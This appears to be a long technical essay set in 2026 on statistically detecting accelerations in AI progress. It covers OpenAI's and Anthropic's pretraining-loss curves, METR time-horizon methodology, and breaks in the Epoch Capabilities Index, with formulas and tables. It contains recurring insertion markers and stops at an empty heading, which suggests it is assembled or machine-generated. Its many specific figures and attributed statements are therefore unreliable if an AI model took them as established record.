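Thirteen points are few for a model with four adjustable numbers (a level, two slopes and a date), and some of the points are not independent. Companies often build several products on one pretrained base, as the similar losses of GPT-4o and o3 suggest. If two products share a base, the second adds a point to the chart but no new information about pretraining. Several such points in a row form a flat line with almost no scatter, so a regression will underestimate the noise.

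The delay formula gives a rough idea of what nine months of data can show. Suppose OpenAI releases six models a year, each with a separately trained base, and the slope changes by 0.134 a year. The table shows how long the change takes to reach three standard errors if the analyst knows the old line and the date of the break.

| Noise in the loss of each model | No level shift allowed | Level shift allowed |
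|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.5 months | 5.6 months |
| 0.02 | 5.6 months | 8.8 months |
| 0.03 | 7.3 months | 11.6 months |

The scatter around METR's first line is probably a few hundredths, since no straight line can follow both the early drop and the flat stretch. By November 2026, then, there were enough data to show that OpenAI's loss had left its previous path, but barely enough, or not enough, to show that the slope had changed rather than that a one-off drop had been spread over several releases. With only three independent bases a year, each delay in the table would be 26% longer.

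thezvi raises the concern that the chart does not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This change could have distorted the earlier slope. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. For a model that predicts the code exactly as well as before, the same total loss is divided among fewer tokens, so the loss per token rises from 0.91 to 0.96. If GPT-4o still scored 0.91, it had improved by about 0.05. Counting this improvement would add roughly 0.015 a year to the earlier slope and reduce METR's ratio from seven to about four. Developers can avoid the problem by reporting loss per character. However, a tokenizer change in 2024 cannot explain a fall that began in 2026.

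OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, but chance is unlikely to explain the fall. All the models predict the same code, so an unusually easy sample lowers every score and has little effect on the differences between them. If the difference between two models' errors on a single token has a standard deviation of 1, 10,000 independent tokens can measure the average difference to within about 0.01. METR's second line falls by much more than that, about 0.12 between February and November 2026.

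A biased sample would be more serious than a small one. Raschka expects some of the gains in pretraining to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include in the training text. Adding code would improve a model's score on OpenAI's test more than it improved the model in general. And if recent AI models wrote part of the test code, newer models might predict it especially well because it resembles their own output. A second series measured on ordinary prose would help rule out both possibilities.

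### Dates on the axis instead of compute

METR's chart plots loss against dates, not compute, and OpenAI has not published each model's compute alongside the losses, so we cannot use the chart to tell whether a scaling law has bent. The next table gives estimates of how much extra compute it would take to reduce loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 if Hoffmann's exponent of 0.155 applied to OpenAI's code. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed loss floor.

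| Assumed floor | Reducible loss at 0.91 | Reducible loss at 0.76 | Compute needed, relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 3× |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 6× |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 19× |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 70× |

Steady growth of 2.5× a year since March 2023 would have multiplied compute by about 29 by November 2026. That would have been enough to reach 0.76 with any floor up to about 0.54, even with no improvement in training methods. Growth of 5× a year would have been enough in every row. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their exponent to general text and much smaller models, so the figures are only a guide. They suggest that the total improvement since GPT-4 is unremarkable, but its timing needs explaining, because almost none of it appeared in OpenAI's mainline models until 2026.

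Better training methods also lower the loss for the same amount of compute. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, thinks these efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, a chart of loss against compute alone would show newer models below the old curve, and an analyst would have to separate progress in methods from a change in the returns to compute.

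### Delayed research and unused compute

LessWrong user gw (2026) proposed an explanation in *gw's Shortform*, based on public information. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its chip supply kept growing. Around March 2026, close to METR's break, it finished a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then use its spare chips for one or more larger runs.

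OpenAI plausibly had time to train a bigger model after Spud. Spud and GPT-6.2 were five to six months apart, according to gw, and outside estimates put a company's largest training runs at three to four months. The chip supply is also consistent with a bigger model. In July 2025, Altman expected OpenAI to bring more than a million processors online by the end of that year, about twice as many as Josh You thought it owned at the start of the year.

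gw does not claim that this account is certainly correct, but considers it the hypothesis that others must beat, and criticised METR for leaving it out. It also makes a prediction. A backlog can be cleared only once, so after the catch-up the loss should fall more slowly again. From 0.99 in November 2022 to 0.76 four years later, the average decline was about 0.058 a year, a reasonable guess at the pace without the delay. The table shows how soon OpenAI would reach the range that Pachocki expects to bring new abilities, if its best model stood at 0.76 in November 2026.

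| Pace of decline | From 0.76 to 0.70 | From 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 a year (METR's recent line) | 5 months | 6 months |
| 0.058 a year (average since GPT-3.5) | 12 months | 17 months |
| 0.022 a year (METR's earlier line) | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |

A loss of 0.68 by the middle of 2027 would be strong evidence for a lasting change in slope. If OpenAI reached that loss only in 2028, the backlog explanation would be more plausible. Unreleased models complicate this test because outsiders learn about them late or not at all.

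### AI-assisted research

The fall could also have come from AI models helping to improve the training of their successors. This would matter more for the future than a cleared backlog, because each improvement could speed up the next.

When the loss began to fall, there was little public evidence that AI had sped up pretraining research. In August 2026, METR's *Q* (2026), an essay on how much AI had accelerated discovery, examined records of progress on seven optimisation problems, including the chess program Stockfish, text compression, and nanoGPT, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. AI models had contributed to the nanoGPT records and to those for an image-recognition task, but neither series showed a clear change in slope. METR did find marked changes in the discovery of software vulnerabilities and mathematical results. The nanoGPT contest is the closest public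 equivalent to pretraining research, although a company's internal work could have advanced faster.

According to Grendel1209's reading of OpenAI's November report (*Grendel1209's Shortform*, 2026), the company's researchers increased their use of AI tokens by about 900% after July 2026, while the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. If the number of experiments limits pretraining research, the extra AI work may have had little effect on it so far. The timing also fits this explanation poorly, because token use grew months after METR's break, and a model finished in early 2026 depended mostly on research from 2025 or earlier.

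Pachocki expects the largest effects to come later. He wrote that a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining, comparable to the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027, and Lorica notes that he expects AI to contribute to it. AI may have contributed to the later models of 2026, but a backlog of human research more easily explains the start of the fall in loss.

### Anthropic's curve

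Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's chart was a measurement artefact. thezvi doubted this but thought it possible. A series from another company, with its own test data and models, was the obvious way to check.

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4, 2026. According to Techkoll, METR concluded that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. METR suggested that this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat in the earlier years, while Anthropic's kept falling.

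Anthropic's loss fell steadily before 2026. This is the most useful part of the new evidence because it suggests that the flat stretch was specific to OpenAI rather than a limit on pretraining in general. That supports both the backlog explanation and Nesov's view that compute kept growing. The faster fall in 2026 makes it less likely that a quirk of OpenAI's codebase produced the whole acceleration. But Anthropic's speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's, which weakens the case for a sevenfold change across the industry.

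METR warns that the two companies used different data, so their losses are not directly comparable. A loss of 0.8 on one company's test might be better or worse than 0.8 on the other's, and equal slopes could represent different amounts of progress. Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves both plot loss over time, so they cannot show whether extra compute still produces the same gains.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he says that scaling up RL greatly increased capability scores while barely changing loss. There is a separate dispute over why those scores show no matching break in early 2026.

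### Those who still see limits

On November 10, 2026, twelve days before OpenAI released its figures, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published its third five-yearly report. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the panel of twelve experts, including Peter Norvig and Sara Hooker. According to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel credited scaling with the main advances of the previous five years, but now saw a shortage of new, high-quality data and thought the compute for leading models cost too much. It expected future progress to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

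This argument is mainly about the supply and price of inputs, so OpenAI's loss figures do not refute it. A company can spend more each year to keep its models' loss falling as predicted, until it can no longer afford to. The panel also found that AI "is not yet paying its way", and that its economic effects did not show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns.

Nesov rejects the idea that pretraining has slowed, but he expects a similar financial limit later, with growth in pretraining compute slowing after about 2028–2029 unless some AI company earns around a trillion dollars a year. He is less worried about data, because developers can train on the same text several times and have had years to prepare for a shortage. For the next few years, the main disagreement is about timing and whether the falling loss is worth the money spent on it.

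The figures are stronger evidence against any claim that pretraining had already stopped improving. OpenAI's loss fell in 2026 despite the data shortage that its employees had described two years earlier. The panel had warned of such surprises, writing that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

It is also unclear how much a lower loss improves a model in practice. Pachocki links a loss of about 0.76 to major results in mathematics, but he did so only after seeing those results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The models of 2026 also had more RL than GPT-4.5, so their success does not show how much pretraining contributed. Ord's claim that extra pretraining brings smaller practical gains remains unresolved, even though the loss is falling again.

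### The 2024 reports in hindsight

The employees who spoke to reporters in 2024 were right about several things. OpenAI's mainline models went almost three years without a lasting improvement in loss, so "stalled" accurately described its progress over time. OpenAI's large run produced a model that the company found hard to sell, and all three companies moved effort from pretraining to reasoning and other later stages.

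Many commentators went further and concluded that the scaling laws had failed. No published evidence supported this in 2024, and the evidence since then suggests that the laws held. GPT-4.5 gained about as much as they predicted, and few other released models had used enough extra compute to test them. Commentators also generalised too readily from OpenAI to the whole industry. Amodei's statement that he saw no levelling off looked self-interested at the time, but it is consistent with the curve that Anthropic published two years later.

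DeepLearning.AI's more cautious summary at the time suggested that the scaling curves might be flattening but that overall progress was not slowing. Progress did continue in 2025, and much of it came from RL and longer reasoning.

In 2024, a statistical test on OpenAI's loss series might well have detected a real slowdown, because the mainline models had stopped improving. But it could not have shown whether pretraining had reached a limit or OpenAI had postponed its larger runs. In 2004, the rising power draw of Intel's chips gave outsiders a physical reason to expect the clock-speed plateau to last. The equivalent evidence in late 2024 was mixed, since the supply of chips suggested a delay and the shortage of text suggested a limit.

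## METR's time horizon: a change of pace on an uncertain scale

Pretraining loss doesn't capture most of what RL adds to a model, so evaluators also test finished models on tasks. The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take people. Its growth appears to have sped up considerably in 2024. Whether that shows a change in AI progress depends partly on the scale, because each doubling of the time a task takes people does not always add the same amount of difficulty for an AI model.

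### From task times to a trend line

METR's calculation has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.
2. An AI model attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails.
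3. METR fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length and finds the length at which it crosses 50%.
4. METR takes the models that set a record on release and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates. The slope gives the doubling time.

The curve in the third step is logistic. In a research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

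p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β].

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1 should complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length can still succeed every time at some tasks and fail every time at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts at one task therefore add little information, and the estimated horizon depends heavily on which tasks METR includes. In early 2026, METR had about 230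 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. To estimate the uncertainty, it redraws families, tasks and attempts at random and refits the curve. The resulting interval often extends a factor of two in each direction.

### Shorter doubling times

METR's first estimate of the doubling time, about seven months, soon looked too long for recent models. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, judged progress that year to be about 50% faster than the historical rate. METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January and added much longer ones in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that horizons on the November version were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a human about a working week.

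| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time (interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4× |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9× |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 | 135 days | 6.5× |
| METR, older tasks | 2023 onward | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6× |
| METR, January 2026 tasks | 2023 onward | 131 days (lower limit 107) | 6.9× |
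| METR, November 2026 tasks | Recent models | about 110 days | 10× |

Changing the tasks in January shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, but barely changed the estimate for all years, which is about 196 days. Revising a test can therefore make a recent bend in the trend look sharper.

A LessWrong user fitted both one straight line and two joined lines to the record-holders. BIC, which penalises extra parameters, favoured two lines. The user then refitted both models thousands of times, each time leaving out a random 20% of the points, and concluded that two lines clearly fitted better. A commenter suspected that the date of the bend would be much less stable than this result. Across the repeated fits, the median date was late April 2024 and half of the dates fell between late February and early May, but 5% fell at the start of 2023 or earlier.

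The true uncertainty is larger than this spread, because any two of the reduced datasets share most of their points. For a simple average, removing 20% of the points at a time gives a spread of only half the true standard error. The date matters for explaining the speed-up because several models without reasoning training were already on the faster line before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024.

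We can use the delay formula to estimate when an analyst could have been confident that the pace had changed. Suppose that METR measures six record-holders a year and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 in natural logarithms. A change in doubling time from 207 to 131 days then takes 1.1 years to reach three standard errors if the old trend line and the date of the change are known, or 1.8 years if the analyst allows for a level shift. A bend in April 2024 would therefore become detectable between mid-2025 and early 2026. This fits Cotra's account in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) of still being unsure in January 2026 whether the recent pace was faster than the long-run trend.

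A speed-up also doesn't show how the trend will continue. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's data. The curves matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### How a curved scale can create a bend

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They fitted

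log[p/(1 − p)] = α − β · f(log₂ t),

where α represents the model's ability and f converts human time into difficulty. All the models share the same f, which may rise quickly in some ranges and slowly in others but may never fall.

The fitted f was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A typical half-hour task was only slightly harder for AI models than a typical two-minute task. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

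A flexible curve can fit noise in the data, so Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs on tasks not used to fit it. They split the task families into five groups and predicted the models' results on each group from the other four. The curved conversion predicted better than a straight one on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit every six months. Doubling a task's length adds one unit of difficulty below 2 minutes and above 32 minutes, but only half a unit in between. The "true horizon" is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The last column shows what an analyst would get by converting difficulty to task length with a straight line from the first point to the last.

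| Month | Ability | True horizon (minutes) | Doubling time over previous six months | Horizon with straight conversion (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 months | 1.3 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 6 months | 3.2 |
| 18 | 3 | 8 | 3 months | 8 |
| 24 | 4 | 32 | 3 months | 20 |
| 30 | 5 | 64 | 6 months | 51 |
| 36 | 6 | 128 | 6 months | 128 |

An analyst who plots the true horizons at month 24 sees that the slope doubled at month 12, even though ability has grown steadily throughout. By month 36 the old slope has returned, and the speed-up looks more like a level shift. The horizons are correct, but it would be a mistake to read their change of slope as a change in the pace of improvement.

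The same scale can hide a real slowdown. Suppose ability starts growing half as fast at month 12, when the model's horizon is 2 minutes. The horizon could still double every six months until it reaches 32 minutes, so the slowdown would not appear on the chart for two years.

METR's published chart is closer to the last column, because METR fits a straight conversion. Nguyen and Fithian's rescaled ability scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. The flat range therefore probably explains little of the 2024 speed-up on METR's chart, even though leading models were passing through that range around then. It matters more for anyone who corrects the horizons, since the corrected series should rise unusually fast between 2 and 30 minutes.

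An overall check can easily miss a flat stretch like this. *BRIDGE* (2026) also estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from AI results and found that a straight line fitted difficulty against log human time well, with an R² of 0.81. But the stretch from 2 to 30 minutes covers less than a quarter of the logarithmic range from one second to 30 hours, so a line can fit most of the tasks and still fit poorly in that stretch.

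The definition of a horizon also affects its growth rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the length of the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR hired. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let x be the logarithm of task length, and let the log-odds of success be α − βx for the model and a − bx for people. The model's 50% horizon is at x = α/β, and the two curves cross at x = (α − a)/(β − b). If α rises while the slopes stay fixed, the crossing point moves β/(β − b) times as fast as the 50% horizon. A human curve 72% as steep as the model's is then enough to explain the whole difference between 6.8 and 1.9 months.

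### Errors in the human times

The human task times are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. But METR's standard calculation treats these lengths as exact.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty through to the final results, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

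The doubling time is more stable because multiplying every task length by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the recent pace it would shift when models reach a given horizon by about four months. The doubling time fell from 207 to 131 days, a 37% reduction that is too large to be explained by the errors ErnestScribbler tested.

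An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks. If it had, and each tenfold increase in length made the recorded times another 20% too short, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would mean a true one of about 3.3 months. If the problem began only with tasks above eight hours, the chart would show a false slowdown when models reached that length.

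METR has already corrected one error of this kind. Until March 2026, its fitting program penalised steep success curves. This tended to lower the horizon estimates for weak models and raise those for strong ones, which made the trend too steep. The correction cut some recent estimates by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling. That is too little to explain the speed-up, but the error was largest for the newest models, where an analyst would look for a bend.

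### When models outrun the longest tasks

None of the tasks in METR's early 2026 collection took people more than 30 hours, and METR warned that horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that interval covers about 13 months of progress. According to Cotra, only 19 tasks took longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

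With so few difficult tasks left, small differences in results produce large differences in the estimated horizon. Suppose an analyst had only 19 tasks of equal length and knew that β was 0.6, close to the value that METR's results imply for Opus 4.6. The table shows how much solving one more task would raise the estimate.

| Tasks solved | Increase in estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| From 9 to 10 | 1.4× |
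| From 14 to 15 | 1.6× |
| From 17 to 18 | 3.5× |
| From 18 to 19 | No finite estimate |

METR's full calculation also uses the shorter tasks, which limit these jumps but can lower a model's estimated horizon when it performs better on them. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without those failures, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% success at a shorter task length.

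The choice of tasks had an even larger effect. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to just over seven hours, mostly because of a handful of machine-learning tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of them. METR also suspects that it has overestimated how long the longest tasks take, since the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Its tentative correction lowers the horizons of leading models by about 30%, but the right reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

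A task ceiling can distort a trend in either direction. The percentage of tasks that models solve must level off as it approaches 100%, which looks like a slowdown. The estimated time horizon can rise sharply at the same point, because the test has too few tasks long enough to show where success rates fall, and the analyst has to extrapolate. METR also doesn't test every release, so a trend line drawn through the record-setting models can miss some near a suspected bend. As of its May 2026 update, METR had published no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

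In January 2026, Cotra's central forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. In March she raised it to over 100 hours, partly because of the Opus 4.6 result and partly because AI agents had completed some very large, precisely specified programming projects. The figure reported in November, about one working week, was above her January forecast but well below her March one, although METR had changed the tasks in between.

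*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also says these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Adding longer tasks extends the range METR can measure, but METR has to rely more on estimated lengths because few people have completed such tasks under timed conditions. The relationship between time and difficulty may also be different for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that it will stay roughly straight beyond the current range.

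Cotra gives a reason why difficulty might rise more slowly as tasks get longer. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long software project usually splits into parts that they can do separately. If very long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, a model that can manage a two-week project may need little improvement to manage a six-month one. Its time horizon would then rise very quickly without a matching rise in ability. Cotra doubts that such projects divide this cleanly, because workers still benefit from understanding the whole. One of her colleagues has instead proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need.

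METR also added open-ended tasks whose results a computer cannot check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, and that METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluation designs useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings show improvement, but the distance between them is not fixed, so an analyst cannot calculate a slope. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on open-ended tasks to remain difficult to establish.

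## The Epoch Capabilities Index: a speed-up and its disputed causes

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from dozens of existing benchmarks, so harder benchmarks can still distinguish the best models when easier ones no longer do. METR, by contrast, has to build new tasks whenever the old ones become too easy. Since April 2024, the top ECI score has risen almost twice as fast as before. Researchers disagree about the cause, and about whether a second speed-up began in late 2025.

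### One scale for models and benchmarks

A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress. Early models score close to zero on the hardest mathematics tests, and recent ones score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link the benchmarks through models that took several of them. They assume that

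score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The calculation finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 actual scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It does not use release dates.

Suppose a model scores 50% on one benchmark and 12% on another, and both benchmarks have an α of 2. The second benchmark is then one unit harder, because σ(−2) is 12%. A later model that scores 50% on the second benchmark must be one unit more capable than the first model, even if nobody tested it on the easier benchmark.

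The formula depends only on differences between C and D, multiplied by α, so it does not fix a zero point or a unit. Ho and colleagues fix both by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its α to 1. Epoch AI's public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so one unit in the paper is about 24 points on the public index. The choice of scale cannot create a bend, because it multiplies the slopes before and after any date by the same factor.

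The index fits a slope, α, to each benchmark, and an error in α can distort the apparent rate of progress. A model that improves from 20% to 80% on a benchmark gains 2.8/α units, so if the fit gives a new benchmark half its true α, progress on that benchmark will look twice as fast as it is. Such errors are more likely for new benchmarks because the fit estimates α from models that were also tested on other benchmarks, and a new benchmark has few of those.

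The S-curve is also a modeling choice. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted held-out scores about equally well. An improvement from 85% to 95% counts three times as much as one from 50% to 60% under the S-curve, but the same under the straight line.

The index is also based on the assumption that one number can describe a model's capabilities. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which tests models on images. Adding more coding benchmarks would therefore raise Anthropic's scores relative to Google's. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, the estimated pace of progress was between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of cases, compared with 0.55 with the full set of benchmarks.

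Companies may also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers advertise than on others. This difference equals about two months of recent progress and is small enough that it could be due to chance.

There is no need to take the logarithm of the index, because it already behaves like a logarithmic scale. Each extra point is associated with a METR time horizon about 17% longer, and this relation explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A straight-line trend in the index therefore corresponds to a time horizon that grows by a constant percentage each year.

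### How soon a simulated speed-up shows

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly the index could reveal an acceleration by simulating models and benchmarks. Capabilities rose by 0.55 units a year until a chosen date, then two, four or eight times as fast. A typical run had 30 benchmarks and 600 models spread over ten years, with each model tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The researchers then fitted two joined lines to the best models, searched for the date of the bend, and reported an acceleration if the second slope exceeded the first by a set ratio.

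With moderate noise, this rule detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when every model accelerated, 27% faster than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

Noise affected the delay most. Raising the noise eightfold made the delay 4.1 times as long on average, close to the factor of 4 that the delay formula predicts.

The rule was fast but had a very high false-alarm rate. In simulations without any acceleration, it produced a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. The rule compares the ratio of the slopes with a threshold but doesn't account for the uncertainty in that ratio, and a line through a few recent points can easily be twice as steep as the old one by chance.

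If one period in ten contained a real doubling of pace and the rule caught all of them, a false-alarm rate of 38% would mean that only 23% of alarms were real. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, and suggest that methods designed for sequential testing might do better.

### The break of April 2024

Ho and colleagues ran the same procedure on real models and found that the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in April 2024. This 1.95-fold increase was just short of the twofold threshold they had set, so it did not count as an acceleration under their rule.

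Epoch AI repeated the analysis on the public index, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Seventeen of them set a record. To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch AI resampled the models at random and refitted the lines each time.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
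| Ratio of slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 8, 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

BIC favoured two lines over one by 3.4, and it also favoured two lines in about 80% of the resampled datasets. The published fit implies a change in slope of roughly 3.1 standard errors. This is just above the threshold of 2.95 that applies when an analyst has searched for the date of the change, and the calculation assumes that the 17 records are independent.

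The slope before the break is less well supported than the slope after it. Only six of the records came before the break, and four of those date from the four months to March 2022, when models had been tested on few of the benchmarks. Their scores have 90% intervals roughly 20 to 30 points wide. Epoch AI says that leaving out models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions.

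A bend can be hard to see even when it nearly doubles the slope. A single line explains 94% of the variation in Epoch AI's records, and two lines explain 96.5%. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, DeLong quotes the investor Paul Kedrosky, who described the trend as "a straight line (at best)" after finding that a line fitted better than an exponential curve. That comparison does not test for a bend, because neither shape contains one.

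The delay formula suggests that an analyst could have recognised this break between March and October 2025. The records scatter by about 3 points around Epoch AI's lines, and about six models a year have set records since early 2024. With that much scatter and that few records, a change of 7 points a year takes 11 months to reach three standard errors if the analyst knows the old line and the date of the break, or 18 months if the analyst also allows for a level shift. Both delays are much longer than the two to three months in the simulation.

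### Eight curves and four measures

Curves other than two joined lines can also describe a speed-up. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves by how well they predicted later data.

| Curve | Assumed path of progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant pace |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump and a change of pace |
| One line or two joined lines, chosen by BIC | At most one sudden bend |
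| Line with a logarithmic term | Pace rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Pace rises, at a rate set by the fitted power |
| Exponential | Pace rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | Score becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch AI applied the curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The test worked as follows:

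1. Fit each curve to the data up to an early date.
2. Predict the results of the following six months and calculate the typical error.
3. Add the next data point, refit the curves and predict again, until the data run out.
4. Average each curve's errors.
5. Leave out individual points or short stretches of data to see whether the ranking of the curves changes.

The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of a speed-up. Separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best across the three measures. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several accelerating curves predicted almost as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate. These curves diverge as a forecaster extends them.

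The winning curve also benefits from hindsight. The ECI test starts with data to June 2024, but nobody could have drawn the second line before OpenAI released the first reasoning models that September.

On WeirdML, one straight line predicted best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused their RL training on these conditions. The other three measures consist mainly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and RL is easiest to apply. The speed-up may therefore be narrower than it appears from the ECI, but WeirdML's record before reasoning models is short, so it is weak evidence of a steady pace.

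### Reasoning models or an earlier change

Epoch AI updated the comparison with data up to September 1, 2026. It found that the best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best models without reasoning. The trend line for reasoning models was already almost 5 points higher in September 2024, a lead equal to about nine months of progress at the slower pace.

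The scores of individual models do not fit this division neatly. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the best score by a model without reasoning rose by 0.3 points. Over the following year it rose by 11 points, reaching 137.6 with GPT-4.5. Progress among these models had therefore begun to speed up before o1-preview, as it had on METR's chart.

GPT-4 may be an unusually high starting point here, as it may be for compute. Later models without reasoning may also have been trained on text from reasoning models. Still, something other than reasoning probably contributed to the speed-up in the spring and summer of 2024.

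Faster growth in training compute probably doesn't explain the speed-up. From three families of Meta's Llama models, Ho and colleagues estimated that capability rises by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. If compute had been growing 5-fold a year, for example, it would have had to start growing 37-fold a year to raise the slope by 0.337 units a year on its own. The estimate of 0.168 is rough, but even the highest figure from the three families, 0.20, would require 27-fold growth a year.

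The updated index shows no second bend in the overall record up to August 2026. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June, close to the trend, and no model had beaten it by mid-August, when the trend was at 164.5. That 2-point shortfall is well within Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval.

### Different companies, different dates

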